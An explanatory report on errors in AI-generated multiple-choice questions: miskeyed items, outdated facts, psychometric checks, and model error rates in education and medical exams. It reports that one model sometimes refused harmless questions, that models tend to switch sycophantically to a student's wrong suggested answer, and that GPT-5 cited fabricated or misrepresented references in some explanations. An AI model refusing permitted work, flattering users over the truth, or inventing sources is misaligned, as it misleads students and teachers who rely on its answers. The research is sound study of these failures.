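# Factual errors and flawed multiple-choice questions from generative AI in education

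## What a good multiple-choice question is and how a chatbot writes one

Teachers, universities and examining bodies now use generative AI to write multiple-choice questions, along with explanations and feedback. Many use a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which is built for conversation on any subject rather than for testing. Chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), programs trained on large amounts of text that write by predicting what comes next. Some of the teaching material chatbots produce is factually wrong. Some questions have the wrong answer marked as correct, and others give the answer away in their wording or test something the teacher did not intend.

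Schoolteachers use these tools mainly for preparation. In Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), a poll of 545 US teachers, 62% had used AI in their work, and 69% of that group had used it to create study guides, quizzes or classroom materials. That is about 43% of all teachers, but it includes those who made only worksheets. Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025) found, on a narrower question, that 25% of US teachers made assessments with AI at least once a month. Only 15% of the AI users in the Ipsos poll had used it for grading or written feedback.

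Chatbots appeal to teachers because they can save time. Brenan (2026), in *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*, reported for Gallup that 59% of US school educators used AI tools last year, and that 64% of those users said it freed time for the parts of the job that matter most to them. The stakes depend on the test. A practice quiz may not affect a grade, a college exam does, and California's February 2025 bar exam, which decides who may practise law there, included questions written with AI.

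### The parts of an item

Test writers call a question together with its answer options an item. The stem is the question text, the key is the option marked as correct, and the distractors are the wrong options. *ItemSight* (Mondal, Sarangi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software for analysing exams, gives a medical example. The stem describes a young man with sudden chest pain and shortness of breath after lifting heavy weights, whose X-ray shows a collapsed lung, and asks for the most likely diagnosis. The key is spontaneous pneumothorax, and the distractors are pulmonary embolism, heart attack and asthma.

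ACVIM's *Question-Writing Guidelines* (2025), written for the exams of US veterinary specialists, define a sound multiple-choice question as one that candidates with the required knowledge can answer correctly and candidates without it cannot.

The item needs a single defensible key, but its distractors need not be wholly false. A widely used item-writing guide from the National Board of Medical Examiners, which works on the licensing exams for US doctors, gives the example of a man with spreading weakness ten days after a respiratory infection (NBME, 2021). All five diagnoses offered are somewhat likely, but experts would agree that Guillain-Barré syndrome is the likeliest. That agreement is enough because the options can all be ranked on one scale. The guide contrasts this with a stem that asks only which statement about pseudogout, a joint disease, is true, followed by options on heredity,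 pain, sex and treatment, which can't be ranked against each other. NBME's test for this problem is to cover the options, since a student who knows the subject should usually be able to answer from the stem alone.

The wrong options, called distractors, have to tempt students who do not know the answer. Mondal and colleagues count a distractor as functional if at least 5% of students choose it. If two of three distractors are so obviously wrong that nobody picks them, a student who is guessing has a one in two chance of being right instead of one in four.

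Finally, nothing in the wording should point to the correct answer. In one of NBME's examples of a bad question, the stem ends with "most likely to be an", and only one of the five options, "asthma attack", begins with a vowel, so a student can choose it by grammar without knowing any medicine. Other faults make a question harder for reasons unrelated to the subject, such as options so long that the question tests reading speed. Testing specialists call both kinds of fault item-writing flaws. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (Moore and Diana, 2026) uses a reference checklist that lists 19 of them.

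### Three ways an item can fail

An item can fail because its content is false, because its construction is flawed, or because it does not measure what the teacher intended.

Suppose an item asks which planet has the most known moons and marks Jupiter as correct. The question is clear, the distractors are plausible and the wording doesn't give away the answer, but Saturn has more known moons. An item whose marked answer is wrong is called miskeyed. By contrast, the medical content of the asthma item may be correct, but the article "an" gives away the answer.

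Questions that test the wrong thing are harder to spot. For *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams*, Isley, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) had an LLM write questions from the course materials of US college classes. For an advanced biochemistry laboratory, it wrote one about which mistake would get a student's final report returned ungraded. A question like this can be accurate and clearly worded, but it tests whether the student read the course rules. A second LLM pass rejected it for that reason. The pneumothorax example has a milder version of this problem. Pneumothorax is the medical term for air around the lung that makes it collapse, and the stem already mentions a collapsed lung, so a student who knows the word can answer without making the diagnosis.

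Passing one of these tests is weak evidence of passing the others, because each needs different evidence. Checking content takes someone who knows the subject, or a good reference work. Many construction flaws, such as the stray "an", are visible to a reader who knows nothing about the subject. Judging whether the item measures the intended knowledge requires knowing what that knowledge was and how students respond. Moore and Diana also treat fluent text, agreement with an answer key and proper measurement of knowledge as distinct properties, and they hold that removing a flaw changes the item but is not yet evidence about the scores. Repairing one fault can even introduce another, as when an editor shortens a conspicuously long key to match the distractors and cuts the qualification that made it true.

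Testing specialists use "validity" to mean how far evidence and theory support the conclusions people draw from test scores. Validity depends on how the scores are used, so the same ten-question quiz may be a good guide to what a class should revise but a bad basis for deciding who passes the year. Scores mislead when a test leaves out part of the subject, as when a general medicine test has only heart questions, or when it also measures something unrelated to the subject, such as reading speed.

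Reliability is a separate property that describes how consistent the scores are. A test made entirely of questions about the course handbook might rank students very consistently, but the ranking would reflect who had read the handbook.

### Measuring an item from students' answers

The simplest statistic is the difficulty index, the share of test-takers who answer the item correctly, so a higher value means an easier item. In *Psychometric analysis of Anatomy MCQs in Modular examination*, items above 70% or below 30% need revision or removal, while NBME is concerned only about those above 95% or below 30%. Moore and Diana point out that an easy item may be appropriate for checking whether students have the background knowledge for a course. The difficulty index depends on the test-takers as well as the item, and is a weak guide to quality.

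Discrimination says more. It is how well an item separates strong test-takers from weak ones, and the usual index takes four steps:

1. Rank the students by their total score on the test.
2. Take the top 27% and the bottom 27%.
3. Count the students in each group who chose the marked answer. Call these counts H (high group) and L (low group), and let N be the number of students in the two groups together.
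4. Compute D = 2(H − L)/N.

Because the groups are the same size, D is the share of the top group that answered correctly minus the share of the bottom group that did. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0.2 is a common minimum.

In a class of 100, for example, each group has 27 students and N is 54. On a sound item, 24 of the top group and 13 of the bottom group might answer correctly. On a miskeyed item from the same test, 5 of the top group and 12 of the bottom group might choose the marked answer.

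| Item | Top 27 choosing the marked answer | Bottom 27 choosing it | Difficulty index (two groups) | Discrimination index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 24 | 13 | 37/54 = 69% | 22/54 = 0.41 |
| Miskeyed | 5 | 12 | 17/54 = 31% | −14/54 = −0.26 |

The sign turns negative because the students who know the subject mostly choose the correct answer and lose the mark, while weaker students choose a tempting distractor that is marked as correct. The difficulty index alone would not have flagged this item, because 31% is just inside the 30 to 70% band, so the question would simply look hard.

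A negative value shows that something is wrong with an item but not what. *Psychometric analysis of Anatomy MCQs in Modular examination* recommends examining such items for a flaw or a wrong key. The next step is to check which students chose each option. *Trusting Your Test Results*, a short guide for medical educators, suggests looking for the reason whenever a distractor draws nearly as many examinees as the key, or more. If the strong students mostly chose the same "wrong" option, the key is probably wrong. If they split between two options, the item probably has two defensible answers.

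The discrimination index can miss factual errors. It defines strong students by their scores on the rest of the test, so it measures how well an item agrees with the rest of the test, not whether its answer is true. If a whole course teaches an outdated fact, its best students will choose the outdated answer, and the false item will score well on the index.

The point-biserial correlation does the same job with every student's answer, where the 27% method discards the middle of the class. It is the ordinary correlation between the item score (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and the total score:

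r = (M₁ − M₀)/s × √(p(1 − p))

Here M₁ is the average total of students who got the item right, M₀ the average of those who got it wrong, s the standard deviation of the totals, and p the share who got it right. If 60% are right and average 72, the others average 64, and the standard deviation is 10, then r is 0.8 × 0.49, or 0.39. *Comparison of Psychometric Performance of Faculty and Student Authored Anatomy Exam Items* also uses 0.2 as the benchmark. *Is a picture worth a thousand words*, a study of illustrated histology questions, notes that the point-biserial and the discrimination index usually agree closely. However, it compared the top and bottom third of the class instead of the top and bottom 27%, so numbers from different papers are not always comparable.

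Both measures are unreliable on classroom quizzes. In a class of 30, the top and bottom groups have eight students each, so if one of them changes one answer, D moves by 0.125. Short tests also inflate the point-biserial, because the item is part of the total it is correlated with. Ten equally difficult, uncorrelated items would each correlate at about 0.32 with their total, well above the benchmark. Leaving the item out of the total removes this effect.

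The indices also depend on who sat the test. An item that 80% of a selective class answer correctly may defeat half of another class. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that estimate each person's ability and each item's properties together, tries to pull the two apart. Isley and colleagues used the two-parameter version:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability that a student answers an item correctly. θ (theta) is the student's ability, on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a student has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Unlike the difficulty index, b goes up as items get harder. The item's discrimination, a, determines how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises around that point as ability increases.

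An average student has a 50% chance of correctly answering an item with difficulty b = 0 and discrimination a = 1.5. The chance is 82% for a student one standard deviation above average and 18% for one the same distance below. With a = 0.5, the last two figures are 62% and 38%, so the item hardly distinguishes these students. Placing students from different classes on one scale requires questions they all answered, so Isley and colleagues gave everyone the same preliminary test of quantitative reasoning.

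The model ignores guessing, so P approaches zero for very weak students even though anyone can guess one of four options correctly about a quarter of the time. A miskeyed item should have a negative a, with a curve that falls as ability rises. Isley and colleagues fitted the logarithm of a, a common choice that keeps a above zero. A miskeyed item can then show up only as a nearly flat curve, indistinguishable from that of a vague item.

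IRT also gives reliability at each level of ability. An item contributes information equal to a²P(1 − P), the contributions add up to a total I, and reliability at that level is I/(1 + I). Ten items with a = 1.5 and b = 0 give a reliability of 0.85 for average students. For students two standard deviations above average, who get nearly everything right, the same ten items give 0.50, so that half the variation in their estimated ability is noise. The older summary for a whole test is Cronbach's alpha, which is high when students who do well on one item tend to do well on the others. It compares the variance of the total scores with the sum of the variances of the k separate items:

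alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of item variances/variance of total scores)

Length helps, and NBME advises 100 or more items for a score that would come out much the same on a second occasion.

These numbers can't be calculated until students have answered the item. Large examining bodies get them by pretesting, which means giving new items to real test-takers without counting them toward scores. A teacher who generates a quiz before school and uses it that morning can judge the items only by reading them.

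### How a chatbot writes an item

A teacher usually types a request, such as one for five multiple-choice questions on photosynthesis with answers and explanations, or uploads a chapter and asks for questions on it. The model then writes the full set in one pass.

A chatbot writes a question one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the request, any uploaded document and the text it has already written. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Because of that randomness, two teachers who send the same request get different questions. Uploading a chapter makes its wording and facts much more probable, but does not limit the output to them.

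The model writes a multiple-choice question by predicting text that resembles what usually follows such requests. It writes the stem first, then the options, the key and an explanation. It predicts the key in the same way as the rest of the text. Because the explanation comes after the key, it will most likely support the key even if the key is wrong. Many current models write out some working before they answer, where they can solve the question and correct mistakes before the teacher sees anything, although the working is also predicted text. Some chatbots can also search the web or run a calculation, which gives them information from outside the model.

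Isley and colleagues describe older question generators in which people first approved a template, such as a + b = ?, and software then filled in the numbers. These systems produced a narrow range of questions, but the key followed from arithmetic. An LLM can write an item on nearly any subject, but its key isn't calculated unless someone adds that step.

More careful methods generate and check questions in several steps. Isley and colleagues put the plain text of each instructor's syllabus, course description and past homework or exams in the prompt. OpenAI's o3-mini model then wrote one question at a time, and a separate request to the same model labelled it good or bad for the course. The labelled questions went back into the prompt as examples. Once 20 questions had passed, the model answered each one itself in a last round of judging. This round removed any question that did not suit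 the course or whose key differed from the model's answer, and kept the ten the model rated hardest. A teacher's single request to a chatbot doesn't include the step of having the model answer its own questions.

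## Wrong facts and wrong answer keys in generated questions

A chatbot's quiz can look finished and still contain false information in the question stem, the answer key, a distractor or the explanation. Many of the best-documented examples come from *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* (An, Acharya and colleagues, 2025), a study that used generated questions in two undergraduate data science courses at Drexel University in spring 2025.

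In courses taken by about 60 students, An and colleagues stopped each lecture every 10 to 15 minutes for five multiple-choice questions. They pasted the notes for that part of the lecture into a prompt, mostly using Google's Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 Flash models, and asked for at least 15 questions to choose from. About two thirds of the questions did not meet their objectives. The rejects include questions that were true but trivial or too easy, and An and colleagues did not count how many had each fault, so the two-thirds figure is not an error rate.

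The questions they kept seem to have helped. Students averaged 89% on a quiz about the week with practice questions and 73% on a quiz about a later week without them. But the two weeks covered different material, so the second quiz may have been harder. The comparison was also between practice and no practice, so it can't show whether generated questions work as well as a teacher's own. The students never saw the rejected questions, so the 89% applies only to generated questions that an instructor had already filtered.

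### Where the error can be

One rejected question asked whether the "arr.rank attribute" gives the number of axes in an array in NumPy, the standard Python library for tables of numbers. NumPy arrays have no such attribute, and the lectures never mentioned one. The correct attribute is ndim. The error is hard to notice because older versions of NumPy had a function called rank that returned the number of axes.

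A question stem can also present advice as a rule. Another question asked for the correct order of steps in using scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, but the lecture had only suggested an order, and at least two of the options would work.

Outdated facts are a particular problem in medicine. In *Leveraging large language models to generate multiple-choice questions for epilepsy education*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had seven recent models write questions on epilepsy. They point out that the International League Against Epilepsy revised its classification of seizures in 2025, so a plausible answer option may use terms that specialists have dropped. A teacher who checks such a question against an older textbook will not catch the error, because the book uses the same terms.

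Exams written by people can also have wrong answer keys. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gave several LLMs existing statistics exams and rechecked every multiple-choice question where no more than one model chose the marked answer. In one high school exam, 2 of the 25 multiple-choice questions had the wrong key. One of them listed three sampling methods in different orders, and the key had "simple random" and "stratified" the wrong way round.

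Sometimes no option is correct. In an example from An and colleagues, a question gives a grid of the numbers 1 to 9 in three rows and asks for the last three rows without the last column. The grid has only three rows, so the answer is its first two columns, with rows of 1 and 2, 4 and 5, and 7 and 8. Three of the options leave out a row, and the fourth has all three rows in reverse order. The notes in the prompt covered this kind of selection, but the model still got it wrong.

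Other items have two correct options. One question, about which cost function people use to train logistic regression (a method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes), listed both log likelihood and cross-entropy. A student could defend either answer, because cross-entropy is essentially log likelihood with the sign flipped, so maximising one minimises the other.

People miss this fault too. An and colleagues give an example of a good practice question, about finding the mean of each column of a table in pandas, another Python library. Two of its options, data.mean() and data.mean(axis=0), give the same result, because pandas averages down the columns by default.

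A correct answer key can also come with a false explanation. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5 answered 159 of 203 orthopaedic exam questions correctly. Researchers checked the references it gave for the 44 wrong answers and for 44 of the right ones, and found fabricated or misrepresented references in 22 of the wrong answers and 7 of the right ones. Checking only whether the answers were correct would have missed those 7. GPT-5 was answering existing questions rather than writing new ones, but a chatbot that explains its own answer key is doing much the same task.

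### Why the text comes out false

An LLM learns facts and style from the same text, but it learns rare facts less well. Nearly every page it trains on helps it write grammatical sentences in the right tone, while a particular drug dose or date may appear on only a few pages. When the model writes about such a fact, it fills the gap with something of the right type, such as a plausible dose or name, and the sentence reads as well as any other.

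Missing or wrong information seems to cause most errors when models answer exam questions. In *Performance stability despite iteration*, 73% of ChatGPT-5.2's mistakes on the 2025 Chinese medical licensing exam were errors of information and 23% were errors of logic. These gaps in knowledge also vary by topic and model. *Benchmarking large language models* tested models on 1,053 practice questions for a Chinese radiation oncology exam. GPT-5.4 missed 59 of the 90 questions on quality assurance, while DS-Expert missed two of the 1,053. A teacher who has found a chatbot reliable in one subject therefore has little reason to assume it will be reliable in another.

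A model can also have the right information and still answer the wrong question. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) reports that in some wrong answers about Scrum, a way of organising software projects, a strong association between two ideas outweighed a restrictive word in the question. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark of 544 questions that are easy for people. In about 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, and missed the detail the researchers had changed. A model could make the same mistake when it generates an item with "except" or "first" in the stem, and write a key that fits the more common question.

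The order of writing also matters. The template in An and colleagues' prompt put the four options before the letter of the correct answer. A person writing the grid question would work out the answer first and then invent three wrong options. A model that follows the template without first working out the answer may write four wrong options, and it would still have to give the letter of one of them as correct.

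Many current models reason before they answer, which helps a great deal with anything they can derive. On mathematical and rule-following tasks, Kelly and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Carbon scored 97.5% on their strictest measure at high reasoning effort and 55.1% at low effort. Across the whole benchmark, the smaller Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% with no reasoning and 44.7% at high effort, and a small amount of reasoning recovered most of the difference.

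Working through a problem before answering doesn't prevent every error. Kelly and colleagues attributed 132 failures to slips in simple text procedures, and in 42 of those the response reached the correct result step by step but then gave a different final answer. Small, fast models accounted for 111 of the 132. Extra reasoning also can't supply a fact the model never learned.

Distractors go wrong for a different reason. A good distractor has to be close to the truth but still false, and these requirements conflict. For example, the most likely text after a question about a drug's effects is a list of its real effects, so a model that predicts likely text will tend to write true statements as distractors unless it checks each one. The more tempting a distractor is, the more likely it is that an expert could defend it as correct.

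### Guessing instead of abstaining

A model that lacks a fact could say so. Declan Jackson and colleagues introduced the benchmark *AA-Omniscience* (2025) for the testing firm Artificial Analysis because, they argue, most benchmarks reward guessing over abstaining. If a wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know", a guess can only help, and the later stages of training reinforce the habit. Their benchmark penalises wrong answers. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, has three measures:

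- Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions.
- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct, which include wrong answers, partial answers and questions the model did not attempt.
- The net score runs from −100 to 100. Correct answers raise it, wrong answers lower it, and declining to answer has no effect.

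Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort has the highest accuracy (79%) and net score (67) of any model. Out of 100 questions, it gets roughly 79 right and 12 wrong, and declines or half-answers the other 9. The net score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones. The hallucination rate covers only the 21 questions it didn't get right, and it gave wrong answers to 12 of those, or 57%.

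Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort guess far less. Both have a hallucination rate of 4%, the lowest of any model. The rate can change quickly between versions. In September, on an older set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 92% for its predecessor.

A low rate doesn't mean that a model can answer many questions correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates at 8%, and a model could reach zero by declining every question.

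These figures overstate the errors in generated quizzes in one respect, because the benchmark asks hard questions, whereas a model that writes its own quiz can choose facts it has seen often. But a request for five questions with answers leaves the model no room to abstain, and few teachers tell the chatbot to return four questions if it is unsure of the fifth, so the figures also understate the errors.

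### The same question, a different answer

A chatbot picks its words with some randomness, so it can answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. Kelly and colleagues measured this by having 18 models answer each of their 544 questions six times. They grouped the questions into 136 families, each with four close variants of one task.

Single-try accuracy is the share of those answers that were correct. The strictest measure is the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it tries each of the four variants four times. If c of the six answers to a variant were correct, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all correct is C(c, 4)/15, where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from c and 15 is the number of ways to choose four from six. The family's score is the product of these chances across the four variants.

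Suppose a model always gets three variants right and gets the fourth right five times out of six. Its single-try accuracy on the family is 23/24, or 96%. Its strict score is 5/15, or 33%.

The best five models had single-try accuracies of 96% to 98% and averaged 85.8% on the strict measure. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91.2% on a single try to 63.0% on the strict measure, partly because it sometimes refused harmless questions. These scores aren't error rates for ordinary quizzes, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some earlier model had failed. About three quarters of the wrong answers also came from misreading images. On text-only questions, the best nine models scored 83% to 97% on the strict measure.

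On average, about half of the shortfall on the strict measure came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions it got right only some of the time. A teacher who asks the same model a question again may therefore catch the inconsistent errors, but the model will repeat the consistent ones.

### Errors in a real exam

The most detailed comparison with human writers comes from Hong Kong, where doctors must pass the Primary Examination on Emergency Medicine to begin specialist training. Each sitting needs 100 new five-option questions. In *AI versus human-generated multiple-choice questions for medical education*, Law, So and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT-4o and a panel of 26 experts the same sample questions and writing guides, and each side wrote 100 questions.

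Six emergency specialists then reviewed all 200 questions, first separately and then in a meeting where they settled disagreements. They knew which questions came from ChatGPT-4o, which could have made them stricter or more lenient with its questions.

| Reviewers' finding | ChatGPT-4o (100 items) | Experts (100 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Factually incorrect | 6 | 4 |
| More than one correct answer, or none | 11 | 1 |
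| Not relevant to emergency medicine | 6 | 0 |
| Wrong level of difficulty for the exam | 14 | 1 |
| Duplicate of another question | 14 | 7 |
| Unclear stem | 3 | 15 |
| Spelling or grammar errors | 0 | 24 |
| Tests only recall or understanding | 84 | 56 |

With 100 questions on each side, chance could easily produce a difference of six factual errors against four, but the gap of 11 to 1 in the second row would arise by chance only about once in 200 comparisons. Law and colleagues counted the faults in that row among the item-writing flaws, but a question with two right answers or none penalises students who know the subject, just as a factual error does. Between 11% and 17% of ChatGPT-4o's questions had a fault from at least one of the two rows, depending on how many had both, compared with 4% or 5% of the experts' questions.

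Even a good model can produce 11 such items. If each of a question's four distractors has a 3% chance of being defensible, about 11% of questions will be flawed.

The questions written by human experts had more visible faults, including more unclear stems and all of the spelling and grammar mistakes. A reader who judges questions by how carefully written they seem would wrongly prefer the AI-generated set.

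ChatGPT-4o's questions were also less demanding. Only 16 of them required students to apply or analyse something, compared with 44 of the experts'. Law and colleagues had not asked for more demanding questions in the prompt, and they think a better prompt would have helped.

Law and colleagues then pasted the reviewers' comments into ChatGPT-4o and had it revise its questions, while the experts revised theirs, until the reviewers approved both sets. Twenty-four doctors took the AI questions as a mock exam and the human questions as the real exam three weeks later. The error counts come from the first drafts, so they don't describe the corrected questions the doctors answered.

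The doctors answered 78% of the AI questions correctly and 69% of the human ones. The real gap in difficulty is probably larger, because they had three more weeks to study before the human set and more reason to try hard on it, both of which should have raised their scores. Average discrimination was similar, at 0.22 for the AI questions and 0.26 for the human ones. Reliability was 0.75 for the AI set and 0.83 for the human set. The correlation between doctors' scores on the two sets was only 0.45, but that figure is rough because it comes from 24 people, fewer than the 34 Law and colleagues had planned for.

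The AI set took 24.5 hours of people's time and the human-written set took 96. Nearly all the saving came from drafting, which took 2 hours instead of 71. Review took 15 hours for the AI questions and 17 for the human-written ones.

### Counts from newer models

Most published error counts come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. *The use of large language models in generating multiple choice questions* (Riehm, Nanji and colleagues, 2026) pooled four studies of ChatGPT 3.5 and Google's Bard and found that experts judged 73% of the questions correct (margin of error from 57% to 87%). Law and colleagues cite earlier studies that found error rates of 30% to 40% for ChatGPT 3.5, but note that these often used weaker prompts.

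In a much more recent count, from October 2026, Li and colleagues gave seven models the same 60 tasks in epilepsy, from basic facts to treatment decisions. They used one prompt, requested one question at a time and allowed no web search. Two clinicians who did not know which model had written each question reviewed the questions against reference material that the team had fixed in advance. An answer key counted as wrong if it conflicted with the evidence, if the explanation did not support it well enough, or if another option was also defensible.

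By that standard, 69 of the 420 keys (16%) were wrong, but the rate varied widely by model. Claude-5 had one wrong key in 60, and Doubao-2.1 had 23. How well a model followed formatting instructions was a poor guide to the accuracy of its keys. Claude-5 needed a second request to fix the format of ten questions, more than any other model, while Qwen3.8 got the format right every time but had 16 wrong keys.

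The reviewers thought only 2 of the 420 questions were usable without changes, mostly because the distractors were weak. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released stronger models since Li and colleagues ran their tests, so the best current error rates may well be lower. These were also specialist medical questions, and a school quiz on photosynthesis should be easier to get right.

### From an error rate to a quiz

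A teacher uses a whole quiz at once, so even a low error rate per item matters. If each item has a probability e of being false, and errors are independent of each other, the chance that a quiz of n items contains at least one false item is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

For a quiz of 40 items this is about 33% at an error rate of 1%, and 92% at ChatGPT-4o's 6% in the emergency medicine study. The expected number of false items is simply e × n, so 0.4 in the first case and 2.4 in the second. Each one is worth 2.5 percentage points of a student's score. Applying the formula to Li and colleagues' counts gives:

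| Model | Wrong keys in 60 | At least one in a 10-item quiz | At least one in a 40-item quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-5 | 1 | 15% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 | 3 | 40% | 87% |
| Kimi-K3 | 3 | 40% | 87% |
| Gemini-3.5 | 6 | 65% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8 | 16 | 96% | over 99.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 17 | 96% | over 99.9% |
| Doubao-2.1 | 23 | 99% | over 99.9% |

The top row is much less certain than it looks, because one wrong key in 60 is compatible with a true error rate between 0.3% and 8.9%. Across that range, the chance that a 40-item quiz has at least one wrong key is between 11% and 98%.

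The formula also assumes that errors are independent. Kelly and colleagues found that this was nearly true even among close variants of the same task. Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score was 80.5%, compared with the 77.4% expected if failures were fully independent. The assumption is less safe across subjects, as GPT-5.4's trouble with quality assurance shows. Suppose a model's average error rate is 6% because it makes no errors on half of all topics and errs on 12% of items on the other half. A 40-item quiz on a single topic then has a 50% chance of containing a false item, rather than the 92% the formula gives, but a quiz on one of the bad topics will contain about five false items on average.

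A 40-item quiz has a 95% chance of containing no false items if the error rate is about 0.13%, or one item in 780. Showing that a model meets that standard would require checking more than 2,000 items and finding no errors. That is several times as many items as Li and colleagues had from all seven models together.

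## How a prompt, a document or a student can mislead the model

A model that would get a question right on its own can get it wrong if the text it works from includes a student's mistaken guess, a lecture transcript full of errors, or an instruction that the person who pasted the text never saw. Questions that already exist online can instead make a model look more reliable than it is.

### A wrong answer in the prompt

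Students often ask a chatbot to check an answer, and the way they ask affects the reply. Models tend to agree with the user even when the user is wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. *Check My Work?* (Arvin, 2025) measured this in five OpenAI models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and three smaller, cheaper versions of them.

The questions came from MMLU, a standard benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Each model answered every question five times, for about 350,000 answers in total. One version simply asked for the right answer. The other four began with a remark that a student might make:

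- "Is it X?", where X is the right answer
- "Is it X?", where X is a wrong answer
- "I'm thinking it's either X or Y", where one of the two is right
- "I'm thinking it's either X or Y", where both are wrong

When the student suggested no answer, accuracy ranged from 68% for GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest model, to 84% for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Naming a wrong answer lowered accuracy in all five models, and naming the right one raised it. The effect was largest for GPT-4.1-nano, which got about 83% of the questions right when the student named the right answer and about 53% when the student named a wrong one. For GPT-4o, the gap between these two cases was only about 8 points.

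Arvin also counted how often each model changed the answer it had given without a remark.

| Model | Switched to an answer the student named | Switched to some other answer | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.4% | 2.6% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.2% | 1.7% | 92.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.3% | 2.2% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.8% | 2.1% | 87.2% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 18.8% | 2.8% | 78.4% |

Some of these switches were to the right answer, since the student sometimes named it. But in most cases the model switched to an option the student had mentioned, as we would expect if it were sycophantic.

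Arvin gives an example of how much a student's remark can change a model's answer. The correct answer was B, and with no remark GPT-4.1-nano gave B a probability of 64%, C 21%, D 14% and A about zero. When the student suggested C, its probability rose to 99%. When the student was torn between A and D, the probability of D rose to 99.9%, while A stayed at about zero. So the model moved to the more plausible of the two options rather than just repeating what the student said. This may be why larger models, which are better at ruling out implausible answers, changed their answers less.

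This behaviour might be partly sensible. A student who has narrowed a question down to two options has given the model some information, and an unsure model could reasonably use it. But a guess from a student who is asking for help is weak evidence about the answer, and in this example it cut the probability of the right answer from 64% to 1%.

The experiment's numbers are a rough guide to chatbots today. Arvin required single-letter replies, so the models couldn't work through the question first, and all five models date from 2024 or early 2025. Models that reason before answering may resist wrong suggestions better, but newer models don't always. GPT-4.1 came out nearly a year after GPT-4o and was generally more capable, yet it switched to the student's answer more often. Arvin also cites an estimate that MMLU's answer key is wrong for about 6.5% of questions, so a few of the "wrong" suggestions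 were actually right.

Arvin argues that sycophancy could widen gaps between students, because those who already understand a topic get better answers than those who don't. This is a prediction, since no students took part in the experiment.

Teachers can trigger the same effect. A teacher who doubts an answer key might ask "Is it C?", wording that Arvin tested. Pasting in the question and asking for the right answer matches Arvin's neutral version. Asking the model to explain why C is correct is probably even riskier, because it takes the answer for granted.

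A prompt can also include a wrong answer deliberately. In *What Don't You Understand?* (2026), researchers gave a model lecture transcripts from online biomedical courses and the wrong answer that students chose most often, and asked it to identify the misconception behind that answer. They acknowledge that the model may rationalise the error using the lecture material. It could then convincingly describe a misconception that few students had, and a teacher might use that description to write distractors or feedback.

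### Errors and gaps in the source

Teachers upload notes partly to keep the model accurate, but the model also picks up any mistakes in them. If a lecturer's notes give the wrong year for a treaty, a chatbot told to use only those notes will probably write a question with the wrong year marked as correct, even if it would have given the right year without them. Comparing the question with the notes won't reveal the mistake because they agree, even if a second model does the comparison.

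Lecture transcripts are a likely source of such errors. Yu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Context Selection and Rewriting for Video-based Educational Question Generation*, collected recordings of 35 lectures from two college courses on AI, with automatic captions from Zoom and YouTube. They note that most earlier collections used textbook passages or transcripts that people had corrected, whereas real captions include filler words, broken sentences and transcription errors. Many of these errors probably do little harm, because a model can guess the intended word. An error is worse when the sentence still makes sense, as when "hypotension" becomes "hypertension" or a "not" is left out.

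An accurate transcript can also leave out what the class was looking at. Suppose a lecturer points to a graph and says the red line levels off sooner than the other one. A model that has only the transcript may write a question about what happens to the red line, which nobody can answer without the graph. The lecturer may not notice this when checking the question, because they remember the graph.

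Arif, Asthana and Collins-Thompson (2024), in *Generation and Assessment of Multiple-Choice Questions from Video Transcripts*, named this problem "contextual specificity" and added it to the usual list of item-writing flaws. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write more than 3,500 questions from transcripts of educational videos. Moore and Diana point out that a question with this flaw can work well inside the video but fail on its own. For example, it could work as a pop-up question halfway through a lecture but be a bad exam question a month later.

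Human raters judged 51% to 65% of the questions they saw to be good, while automated checks passed 15% to 25%. Those figures cover every kind of flaw, including weak distractors, which were among the most common, so they don't show how many questions depended on a missing diagram. Moore and Diana note that the raters and the software used different criteria, so the gap doesn't show which was more accurate. The models are also several generations old.

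Later work has tried to improve what goes into the prompt. Yu and colleagues gave a model a moment in a lecture and the correct answer, and asked it to write a question to match. They compared several ways of preparing the source:

1. Give the model the whole transcript.
2. Have an LLM pick out the relevant passage first.
3. Have the LLM also rewrite that passage as short statements that contain the answer.
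4. Add information from the slides, using text descriptions of them by GPT-4o-mini.

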